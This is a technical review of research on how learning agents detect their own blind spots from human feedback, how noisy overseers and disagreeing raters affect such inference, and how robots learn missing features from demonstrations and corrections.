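Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, examined why demonstrations gave such poor results. The Dawid-Skene algorithm looks for two groups of situations with different label rates, without a definition of a blind spot. With a perfect demonstrator, the Catcher data contained three groups. On the left side of the screen, where all fruits are good, the learner and the demonstrator always acted the same way. In safe situations on the right side, they sometimes differed harmlessly. In the blind spots, they also differed some of the time.

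The algorithm separated situations without any mismatches from all the others, which grouped many safe situations with the blind spots. It classified only 47.7% of situations correctly. When the demonstrator instead chose at random among acceptable actions, harmless mismatches occurred throughout the safe situations. This made the safe group more uniform, and accuracy rose to 92.9%, although there were more misleading labels in total.

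Better classification didn't produce better play. With the perfect demonstrator, the learner asked at 28.8% of steps and earned 44.9 points. With the varied one, it asked at 15.4% and lost 9.7 points, because the algorithm had underestimated α, the share of blind spots. The researchers set the threshold for asking to make the learner predict about as many blind spots as α implies, so a low estimate makes it ask too rarely. When they estimated α from perfect demonstrations, which made up a third of the data, and the rest of the model from varied ones, they got better results than with varied demonstrations alone.

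Corrections did not cover every state, so after an overseer's interruption, the learner predicted where it would have gone next and marked those states as unacceptable too. In both games, this brought its reward closer to that of a learner that always asks, but it risked marking some safe states as unacceptable.

### What happens to the fixed row if the overseer errs

The fixed safe row is correct for a simulated overseer who never errs. Suppose a hazard is present on 10% of visits to a blind spot, and the robot receives one refusal in ten visits to a situation. If the overseer never errs, that refusal proves the situation is a blind spot.

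Now suppose the overseer gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. The probability of a refusal in a safe situation is 5%. In a blind spot, it is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%. The same record of one refusal in ten favours a blind spot by a factor of only

$$\frac{10 \times 0.14 \times 0.86^{9}}{10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9}} = \frac{0.360}{0.315} \approx 1.14.$$

A proof has become almost no evidence at all. If 20% of situations are blind spots, the results for other records of ten visits are:

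| Refusals in 10 | Blind spot, if the overseer never errs | Likelihood ratio with 5% error | Blind spot, with 5% error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8% | 0.37 | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.14 | 22% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.5 | 47% |
| 3 | 100% | 10.9 | 73% |

A learner that keeps the fixed row with this overseer will wrongly classify more safe situations as blind spots as it gets more feedback. After ten visits to each, 40% of safe situations will have at least one refusal (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and after fifty visits, 92% will. The robot will then ask in almost every situation.

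More feedback helps if the designers know the error rate and put 5% in the safe row. Each refusal then multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 2.8, and each approval by 0.91. Over 100 visits, a blind spot is expected to produce 14 refusals, which favour a blind spot by about 350 to 1, while a safe situation is expected to produce 5, which favour safety by 74 to 1.

If the designers don't know the rate, they can have the algorithm estimate both rows, as it does with action mismatches. With enough data, it may find one group of situations with 5% refusals and another with 14%, and classify the first group as safe. But a perfect overseer would produce the same labels if a hazard were present on 5% of visits to the first group and 14% of visits to the second. In that case, every situation would be a blind spot.

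How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose, as before, that the robot loses 10 points for opening a door when that is unacceptable and 0.5 for asking. If the hazard is present on one visit in ten, the expected harm from a blind spot is 1 point per visit, so the robot should ask if a blind spot is more than 50% likely. One refusal in ten is then enough if the overseer never errs, but three are needed if the overseer errs 5% of the time. If the harm is 100 points, the threshold falls to 5%, and the robot should ask even after ten approvals, whichever row it uses.

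### Using features to recognise the overseer's mistakes

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, dropped the assumption of a perfect overseer. In this version, the learner's sensors record many features, but the learner ignores those that made no difference in the simulator. For instance, a driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances ignores its ambulance detector.

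The learner first fits a model that predicts a person's actions from all the recorded features. It keeps the features that improve the prediction when added to those it already uses. It then checks each disagreement between its own policy and the person's. If one of the newly found features is present, it labels the disagreement as its own blind spot, and otherwise as a random mistake by the person. Two models trained on these labels predict where the learner and the person are each likely to fail, and whichever has the lower predicted risk takes control.

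In the driving simulation, the person had trouble with trucks and the agent with ambulances. As the researchers made the person act at random more often, the shared system performed worse, but still better than the agent or the person alone. The system also needed carefully selected features. Trees were green in the simulator and red in the real world, and a version that kept every feature linked red trees to its own blind spots. Since red trees were everywhere, it always handed control to the person.

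Like the refinement method for competence-aware systems, this approach depends on what the robot records. If the delivery robot records handles but ignores them, it can attribute refusals at pull doors to its own blind spot and refusals at push doors to the overseer's mistakes. If it doesn't record handles, it attributes every refusal to the overseer's mistakes. This error is the opposite of the one in the fixed row, and it is more dangerous when the refusals are right.

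### Estimating noise and blind spots together

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) models noisy behaviour and missing context together, but attributes both to the actor instead of the overseer. An observer who knows the full situation and the best policy watches the actor make mistakes and infers which features the actor can't perceive. The model assumes that the observer always knows which actions are errors.

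The model, called the Generative Error Model (GEM), has two unknowns. A list **b** marks each feature as visible or invisible to the actor. A noise level η, between 1% and 40%, is the probability that the actor chooses an action at random. Otherwise, the actor fills in the invisible features with some assumption and does what would be best if that assumption were true. Given a series of actions *a<sub>i</sub>* in known situations, Bayes' rule gives

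$$P(\mathbf{b}, \eta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\mathbf{b})\,P(\eta)\prod_i \sum_{s} P(s \mid o_i)\;\pi(a_i \mid s, \eta),$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is what the actor can see after **b** has hidden some features, *s* is a situation the actor might assume, and π is the best policy with noise η added.

In the first test, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it was colour-blind and treated everything as green. It also chose 10% of its actions at random. After 100 observations, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see its distance from the object but not the object's colour.

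The researchers then raised the share of random actions to 30% and compared GEM with a version that fixed the noise at 1%. The fixed version attributed the random actions to extra blind spots the agent didn't have. GEM attributed much of the randomness to noise and recovered the true blind spot.

To see why, take a simplified case in which an actor chooses between two actions ten times and gets two wrong. If a blind spot hides the feature that determines the right action, each choice has a 0.5 chance of being right, and any particular sequence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. If there is no blind spot and the actor chooses at random 1% of the time, each action is wrong with probability 0.005, because half of the random choices are right. The sequence then has a probability of 0.995⁸ × 0.005², or 0.000024, so a blind spot is 41 times likelier. With 30% noise, the probability without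 a blind spot is 0.85⁸ × 0.15², or 0.0061, and the evidence favours no blind spot by 6 to 1. Under a model with no noise, every mistake has to come from something the actor can't see. The fixed safe row has the same effect on an overseer's mistaken refusals.

GEM was much less successful at estimating the noise itself. In the test with 10% random actions, it assigned the highest probability to a noise level of 40%. The researchers suggest using more informative priors, perhaps from experts. Overestimating the noise did little harm in this test because the colour-blind agent's mistakes were systematic. With subtler blind spots, a model that overestimates the noise could misclassify real ones as random mistakes.

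In the second test, people looked at a menu for two minutes and then prepared the dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. Salt and sugar looked identical, which created a deliberate blind spot. Of the 2,420 recorded actions, about 24% were errors, with 7% due to confusing salt and sugar and 17% due to other causes, such as forgetting an ingredient.

The model had to identify which ingredients, up to three of the 14, each person couldn't recognise. There are 470 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.2% of the time. GEM found the exact answer for about 30% of participants. It did almost as well as a version whose designers had set the noise rate to 20%, while a version fixed at 1% did very poorly and again found blind spots that didn't exist.

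Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that when the actor's behaviour is very noisy, either blind spots or noise can explain the same mistakes, so the result may depend on the priors. The kitchen study also didn't test people as overseers, a test the 2020 paper had left to future work. According to that paper, real overseers would probably provide less data and correct the learner late, so a refusal might refer to an action the learner had already finished.

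## Studies of what rater disagreement consists of

Realistic estimates of overseer noise have to come from studies of human raters. Some researchers asked the same rater the same question again, and others asked raters to explain their answers and checked whether the reasons held up. Most of this work concerns labels on text.

### Asking the same people again

Few dataset builders ask the same annotator to label the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

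They then ran their own test with four tasks, each using 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed on. Crowdworkers decided whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one statement followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). Thirty people started, and 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

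| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with earlier answer | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

The last column applies the covariance identity for repeat labels to their results. Overall, two people disagreed 33.3% of the time, and one person contradicted an earlier answer 25.8% of the time. Lasting differences between people explain the gap of 7.5 points, which is 23% of the disagreement. The other 77% is no more than the disagreement between people's own repeated answers. Memory and changes of mind could bias these shares in either direction. The researchers picked contested items, so the contradiction rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary ones.

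All 16 workers were inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. The most consistent worker gave the same answer on 81.5% of the 200 items they rated twice, and the least consistent did so on 67.5%. The standard deviation across workers was 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 3.1 points if they were all equally consistent. Removing the least consistent workers would therefore have changed the result little.

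Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use the two agreement rates to classify items. They expected an item to be subjective if people disagreed with one another but not with themselves, and to be ambiguous, difficult or poorly labelled if they also disagreed with themselves. To test this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task. Agreement rates also did not differ significantly among the three groups of items. Repeat labels can measure how much disagreement is stable, but neither they nor the researchers' judgements of the items reliably showed its cause.

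A study of images found a similar result over a longer interval. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, took frames from online videos and asked people how likely each frame was to come from an event such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the six most prolific raters each scored 60 of their images again. Their new scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different raters.

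If these correlations are treated as rough shares of variance, about 67% of the variation comes from differences between images that all raters see, 12% from stable personal readings, and 21% from inconsistency. About a third of the variation that raters don't share is therefore stable, which is close to the figure for entailment. The researchers suggest that people looked at different parts of a picture, had different background knowledge, or turned their impressions into percentages differently. These shares are rough because only five people took the repeat test.

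Consistency can also differ between two parts of the same judgement. In Shvets's study of Sumerian myths, the reader divided the myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, repeating the task for a total of three readings, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The reader had designed the seven labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. In one myth, when the reader relabelled a passage, the new label matched a neighbouring passage's label 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. If overseers behave like this reader, they may reliably notice that a situation has changed but label the change unreliably.

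### Asking raters for their reasons

Having a rater label an item again can show that their answer changed, but not whether the first answer was a mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from genuine disagreement by collecting raters' reasons for their labels. They used natural language inference, a task in which a person reads a premise and decides whether a second statement follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

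Four annotators labelled 500 items from a collection chosen for disagreement. They could give an item more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. They wrote 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it to that item later did not endorse their own explanation for it. A separate, stricter check keeps an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.

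| | Before checking | Accepted by its author | Accepted by peers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, summed over items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The annotators judged 129 of their 878 labels, or 15%, to be errors. If every item had a single right answer, the average would be one label per item. The excess over one fell from 0.76 to 0.50 when annotators checked their own labels, so about a third of the variation was error and two-thirds was legitimate. When peers judged the labels, the excess fell to 0.28, so less than two-fifths of the variation was legitimate. The share of variation that counts as error therefore depends heavily on who judges the labels.

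Weber-Genzel and colleagues also state that annotators found errors in 188 items (37.6%). This figure probably counts every item in which at least one author did not endorse an explanation. Under the definition above, the 129 erroneous labels can affect at most 129 items (26%).

Some errors were plain slips. One annotator marked a statement about Jesuits in Asia as entailed and explained that the speaker did not understand, which had nothing to do with the text. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this explanation. In a less clear case, the premise said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second statement said that it could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew their explanation for the label, but two of the other three accepted it.

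That annotator may have spotted a mistake, or may have found a colleague's argument more convincing. The second round showed annotators reasons they had not seen before, so a change of verdict isn't purely overseer noise. But annotators who recognised their own sentences may have defended them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also asked AI models to pick out the errors. GPT-4 did best of the models but worse than people.

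Annotators' explanations also show differences that their labels don't. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the VariErr explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as noting that the text does not mention something, or drawing on background knowledge. They did the same for 1,404 explanations from LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 items, and compared four annotators from each dataset.

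Two annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label, but choosing the same label was a less reliable sign that they had reasoned in the same way. Even on items where all four annotators chose the same label, two explanations were of the same type only 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. Annotators also had different habits of reasoning. One LiveNLI annotator inferred from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 16% and 20%.

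Two overseers can give the same label for different reasons, and those reasons can lead them to disagree later. Suppose both refuse to let a robot through a door, one because it is a pull door and the other because a meeting is in progress. Their labels will conflict when the robot reaches a pull door to an empty room. A learner that records only the refusals cannot predict this conflict.

Annotators can also choose different labels for similar reasons. In one LiveNLI item, the premise described an author's hunches, and the second statement was that they were unrealistic. Two annotators both pointed out that the text doesn't settle the matter, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". Clearer instructions about the labels might have removed the conflict.

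### Testing for a single shared truth

Before averaging labels, a developer has to assume that there is one right answer to recover. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to test this assumption. They treat a label as a measurement that combines the truth about an item with four other influences:

- Instance difficulty, β<sub>*j*</sub>, makes item *j* hard for everyone.
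- Annotator tendency, ρ<sub>*i*</sub>, is a lasting trait of person *i*, such as expertise or carelessness.
- Situational noise, σ<sub>*ijt*</sub>, varies from one occasion *t* to the next, for example because of fatigue.
- Interpretive difference, δ<sub>*ij*</sub>, is person *i*'s own stable reading of item *j*.

If the first three are enough to explain the labels, a single truth μ<sub>*j*</sub> lies behind each item, and the tendency to give the correct label is

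$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

A logistic function turns this tendency into a probability. If interpretive differences matter, each person has their own truth, μ<sub>*j*</sub> + δ<sub>*ij*</sub>. Situational noise corresponds to overseer noise in the crossed design. The annotator tendency resembles that design's overseer component, and the interpretive difference resembles its interaction component.

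Chew and colleagues fitted models of this kind to VariErr with two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, most of the structured variation lay between items. The standard deviation, on the log-odds scale, was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across trials. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, but the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the labels, so the relationship is partly circular. Sentence length, word overlap and other text features explained almost nothing, so none of them would be useful for telling noise from missing context.

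The pattern reversed when an error was defined as an annotator later rejecting their own explanation. The standard deviation was 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across items. An annotator one standard deviation above the average would withdraw about 21% of their labels, compared with about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below. Errors in the same data can therefore be attributed mainly to the items or mainly to the annotators, depending on how correctness is defined.

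Their test for a shared truth avoids choosing a standard. It asks who accepts whose explanations:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{accept}) = \text{baseline} + \text{item} + \text{labeller} + \text{judge} + \text{labeller–judge pair}.$$

If there is one truth and some items are simply hard, the variance between items should far exceed the other variances. If people have their own truths, the labeller and pair variances should far exceed the item variance, because some people will consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject that of others. On VariErr, the variances were:

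| Source | Variance |
|---|---:|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the result is mixed by their own criterion. The labeller and pair variances add up to about a quarter of the item variance, when the criterion requires them to be much larger. The biggest source of variance is the judge, which could mean only that some annotators were stricter than others about the same truth. The pair variance may not reflect a shared way of reading either. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own work, and a habit of approving it would also create pair variance. Four annotators are also few for estimating how much people differ in general.

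The test would be more informative with a larger group of annotators and with self-judgements left out. Chew and colleagues caution that even strong alignment between particular people would not prove that they hold different but equally valid views. Those people may have learned the same shortcut or had the same training.

### Groups with different right answers

Between one truth for everybody and one for each person lies the possibility of one for each group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built this into a relative of the Dawid-Skene model. The designers state in advance which group each rater belongs to. For each item *i*, the model then estimates a right answer *T<sub>ik</sub>* for each group *k*. It also estimates how often each rater *j* answers attentively, θ<sub>*j*</sub>. The probability that the rater gives answer *a* is

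$$P(a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a = T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

where the bracket equals 1 if *a* is the group's right answer and 0 otherwise, and ξ<sub>*j*</sub> describes what the rater does when not paying attention.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority whose right answers sometimes differed from the majority's. Each of 500 items received five labels. NUTMEG's estimates of how attentive each rater was correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has one right answer. A designer who used MACE could mistake disagreement among attentive raters for carelessness.

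Inferring the views of a small group takes many more labels. When 10% of answers were careless and the groups differed on a fifth of the items, five labels per item were enough to infer the minority's views with 92% accuracy if the minority made up 30% of raters. If it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few. With five labels per item, 59% of items (0.9⁵) have no label from a minority that small, so the model has to infer the minority's view of those items from other items.

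On real ratings, the method helped only when the chosen groups actually differed. Ivey and colleagues divided raters by age, gender, race or education and trained classifiers to predict the answers of new raters. NUTMEG's labels improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) suggest a likely reason in *Who and What?*, which analyses 262 people's ratings of 1,500 comments from the same offensiveness data. After allowing for differences between individual raters, they found that no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words, but that effect depends on the comment as well as the rater.

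NUTMEG treats any stable difference within a group as carelessness. In the building example, each overseer refuses three doors in ten, but the doors differ because each overseer knows about different meetings. NUTMEG would find a single group of inattentive overseers, even though repeat labels would show that each one was perfectly consistent.

### Reasons for divided preferences between chatbot answers

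The studies so far mostly concern labels with a small set of categories. Raters who compare chatbot answers have to decide something broader, which answer is better overall. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of such comparisons. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000, each judged by three to five. Not counting splits in which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

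The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, then checked them on 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares overlap:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
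| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals, each of four categories | 4–20% | 0–4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Many of these causes are forms of missing context. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other began to act like one. Which answer was better depends on what the user wanted, and the request didn't make that clear. The right length for an answer also depends on who is reading it, and the right complexity depends on what the reader already knows. In some of the disputes over refusals, both chatbots refused and raters disagreed about which refusal was better.

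"Errors" in this table are mistakes by the chatbot, such as invented facts, not slips by raters. Raters can miss a mistake or disagree about how much it matters. If they disagree because only one of them knows that a claim is wrong, showing both a correct source might settle the dispute.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors, but their evidence shows only that preferences could explain the splits. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had asked raters for their reasons, whereas Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, length is an obvious explanation for a split, but the rater who chose the longer answer might have chosen the shorter one the next day. The researchers also left out splits made up only of ties and slight preferences, where indifference was especially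 likely.

### Preferences that change on a second asking

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't reflect any stable preference. They draw on survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Other inconsistent answers come from measurement artefacts, such as a misunderstood task, or from genuine preferences that haven't yet settled.

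Their evidence comes from two datasets of ratings on scales of about 100 points. In one, PRISM, people rated chatbot replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical replies to identical messages at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

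The classification involves judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a greeting as content that gives nobody a reason for a stable preference. But PRISM's raters gave their ratings during conversations, and the rest of a conversation might have affected how a greeting came across. In that case, some of the apparent non-attitudes would be cases of missing context.

It is also unclear how common such changes are in PRISM. The main text reports inconsistent scores in 20% of 683 pairs of ratings, while an appendix that uses the same threshold for message similarity reports them in 55% of 43,933 pairs. The larger set may include pairs where similar messages received different replies, in which case different scores would be reasonable.

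In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that had the same meaning in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. These percentages come from only three pairs, so they could be quite different for other requests.

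The argument matters in practice if removing inconsistent raters changes the harm labels. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of the same person's scores. When they split the raters at the median, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

According to the main text, removing the less consistent half of raters flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix instead gives counts from a test in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared their majority label with that of the full pool. The two majorities differed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Those 17 prompts are 18.6% of the total only if the test covered about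 91 prompts.

The count of 11 shows that removing the consistent raters changes labels too. Consistent raters were also stricter, so splitting the pool by consistency separates strict raters from lenient ones. Any such split would flip some borderline labels, whether or not the removed answers were noise.

Another problem with the consistency measure is that it doesn't use repeated items. Suppose a theme contains a question about drug laws and a request for help with making drugs. A rater who scores both at 95 looks consistent, while one who scores the question at 5 and the request at 95 looks inconsistent, despite having noticed a difference that matters. A developer who filters raters by this measure could discard those who are sensitive to context and keep those who apply one rule indiscriminately. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

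The finding that personal traits barely predict inconsistency fits the small differences between raters in the test by Abercrombie and colleagues. In PluriHarms, the variance in inconsistency between themes was over four times the variance between raters. Developers may therefore learn more by finding the topics that people rate inconsistently than by looking for bad raters.

As a basic check of rater consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, the standard error of a 75% consistency rate is about 10 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to raise suspicion about a rater who answers at random, but not to rank the 16 people whose rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%. Pooling the repeats by topic would give more precise estimates.

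The positions of Zhang and Ghafouri can be reconciled because the two groups studied different things. Zhang and colleagues studied conflicts between raters but did not ask any rater twice. Ghafouri and colleagues studied how individual raters' answers change, not why raters disagree with one another. A rater can have a reason for preferring the longer answer and still choose differently when asked again. To find out how many of the pairs that divided raters reflect lasting preferences, researchers would have to show the same raters the same pairs again.

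### From labelling text to approving actions

The rates measured in these studies are poor guides to how often overseers err when approving an AI agent's actions. The raters' task was to judge a text or picture, but an overseer may be doing something else when a request arrives, and can approve it without reading it. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that had already divided people, so their 26% contradiction rate is probably too high for routine requests. For requests that overseers barely read, the rate could be too high or too low, because someone who always approves never contradicts themselves.

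Approval without reading also produces only wrong approvals, never wrong rejections. Suppose three doors in ten are pull doors, and the overseer reads a random half of the robot's requests, answers those correctly, and approves the rest. The overseer then approves 85% of the requests. If the robot asks twice about the same door, the two answers differ 15% of the time.

Pull doors make up 30% of the doors, and every refusal was correct. A learner that assumes equal rates of mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals would infer an error rate of about 8%, and conclude that only 8% of the doors are pull doors and that half of the refusals were mistakes. When an approval and a refusal of the same door conflict, the refusal is the better evidence, because the overseer must have read that request.

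A model with separate rates for the two kinds of error, like the two rows of the Dawid-Skene matrix, can represent this overseer. Designers can also measure the share of requests that go unread by including some that the overseer should clearly refuse. If the overseer approves half of these, about half of all requests are going unread, and dividing the 15% refusal rate by 0.5 recovers the 30% of pull doors. The estimate will be off if the overseer reads risky-looking requests more carefully than others.

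An overseer may approve every request of a certain kind without checking it, such as requests about closed doors. The repeated approvals would agree perfectly, and a learner would mistake them for a firm view. Asking for reasons might reveal this habit even though repeat labels can't. To adapt the VariErr procedure, the overseer could give a short reason for a sample of approvals and refusals, then later judge those reasons alongside a recording of the door. An overseer who never looked at the handle would have trouble explaining why the robot could open the door.

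## Robots that ask which feature is missing

An overseer can often name a missing feature faster than a robot can find it by testing its sensor readings. But questions take people's time, so before asking, the robot needs a sign that its features are inadequate. A common sign used in robotics is human input that makes little sense under any reward the robot can express.

### The rationality coefficient

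Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table while a person guides or pushes it. The robot describes each path ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ), such as closeness to the table, and its reward is their weighted sum, θ·Φ(ξ). It treats the person as noisily rational, meaning that better paths are likelier but never certain. Written with rewards instead of the paper's costs, the probability that the person chooses path ξ is

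$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi')}}.$$

The rationality coefficient, β, is zero for a person who chooses at random and grows as the person chooses the best path more reliably. With two options, the choice model is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by β. Doubling every weight and halving β gives the same probabilities, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector θ at 1.

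Designers usually set β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate it together with the weights. The most likely β is high if some set of weights explains what the person did, and low if none does, because the person's choices then look random under every set.

The delivery robot shows why a low β is ambiguous. If its only feature is whether it opens the door, with a weight of +1 or −1, β equals the Bradley-Terry reward gap, which is 0.85 in both the noise world and the context world. If the overseer approved 99% of requests, β would be 4.6. β could be low because the overseer is careless or because the robot has no feature for the handle.

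A full demonstration contains more information than a yes or no. In one example, a robot arm's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. A slightly clumsy demonstration of staying near the table still led the robot to infer the right weights, with a moderately high β. Distance to the person's body wasn't among the features, so a perfect demonstration of staying away from it spread the probability over all the weights at the lowest values of β. But a very careless demonstration would have the same effect, because when β is near zero, every set of weights predicts the same random behaviour.

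Tests with 12 people showed how easily β can mislead. When they demonstrated keeping the cup away from the laptop, a task for which the robot had every feature it needed, a typical good demonstration gave a β of about 100. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered it to about 1 because two people had moved the cup too close.

When the same people tried to keep the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature summed the cup's height over the whole path, so the ideal path under its reward dropped straight to the table. Their demonstrations therefore looked noisy, although the people weren't careless and the robot had the relevant feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people choose.

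A high β can also be wrong. From one starting position, some people who were keeping the robot away from their own bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. This risk grows as robots get more features, because some combination of them will explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more varied input until no wrong explanation fits all of it.

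### Learning less from unexplained input

For a push on a moving arm, the robot needs a faster estimate of β. Let *u* be the person's push, and let *u*\* be the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people mind the effort. If the robot knows about distance to the table, a straight push towards the table gives a high value. A twist that straightens a tilted cup may also bring the arm slightly closer to the table, but most of its force does nothing for that feature, so the value is low.

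Using pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew, the robot converts this estimate into *p*, the probability that its features explain the push. It then updates its weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p\,\big[\Phi(\text{corrected path})-\Phi(\text{planned path})\big],$$

where α is the learning rate. When *p* is 1, the robot learns from the push in full. When *p* is 0, it ignores it.

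Twelve people compared this robot with one that always learned in full. When the robot lacked the feature people were correcting, learning less brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they intended. When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding them. Learning less had kept it from learning something false about the table, but it still had no feature for the tilt of the cup.

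Discounting the input is enough if it was a slip or a one-off request and the robot's existing behaviour is safe, but not if the same correction keeps coming back. A delivery robot that discounted its overseer's refusals would keep trying to open pull doors and would discard the evidence it could have used to learn to stop.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot returns control when it can't explain what the person is doing. It then watches the person finish, learns the new goal and adds it to the goals it can assist with.

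### Demonstrating the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) designed a robot that asks for feature traces when β falls below a threshold. A trace is a movement that starts where the missing feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away.

Each earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than each later one. The robot trains a neural network on these pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumes that all traces have about the same starting value and about the same ending value. A typical trace had 39 states, which make 741 pairs, so ten traces provide about 7,500 comparisons. After learning the feature, the robot returns to the correction it couldn't explain and uses it to set the feature's weight.

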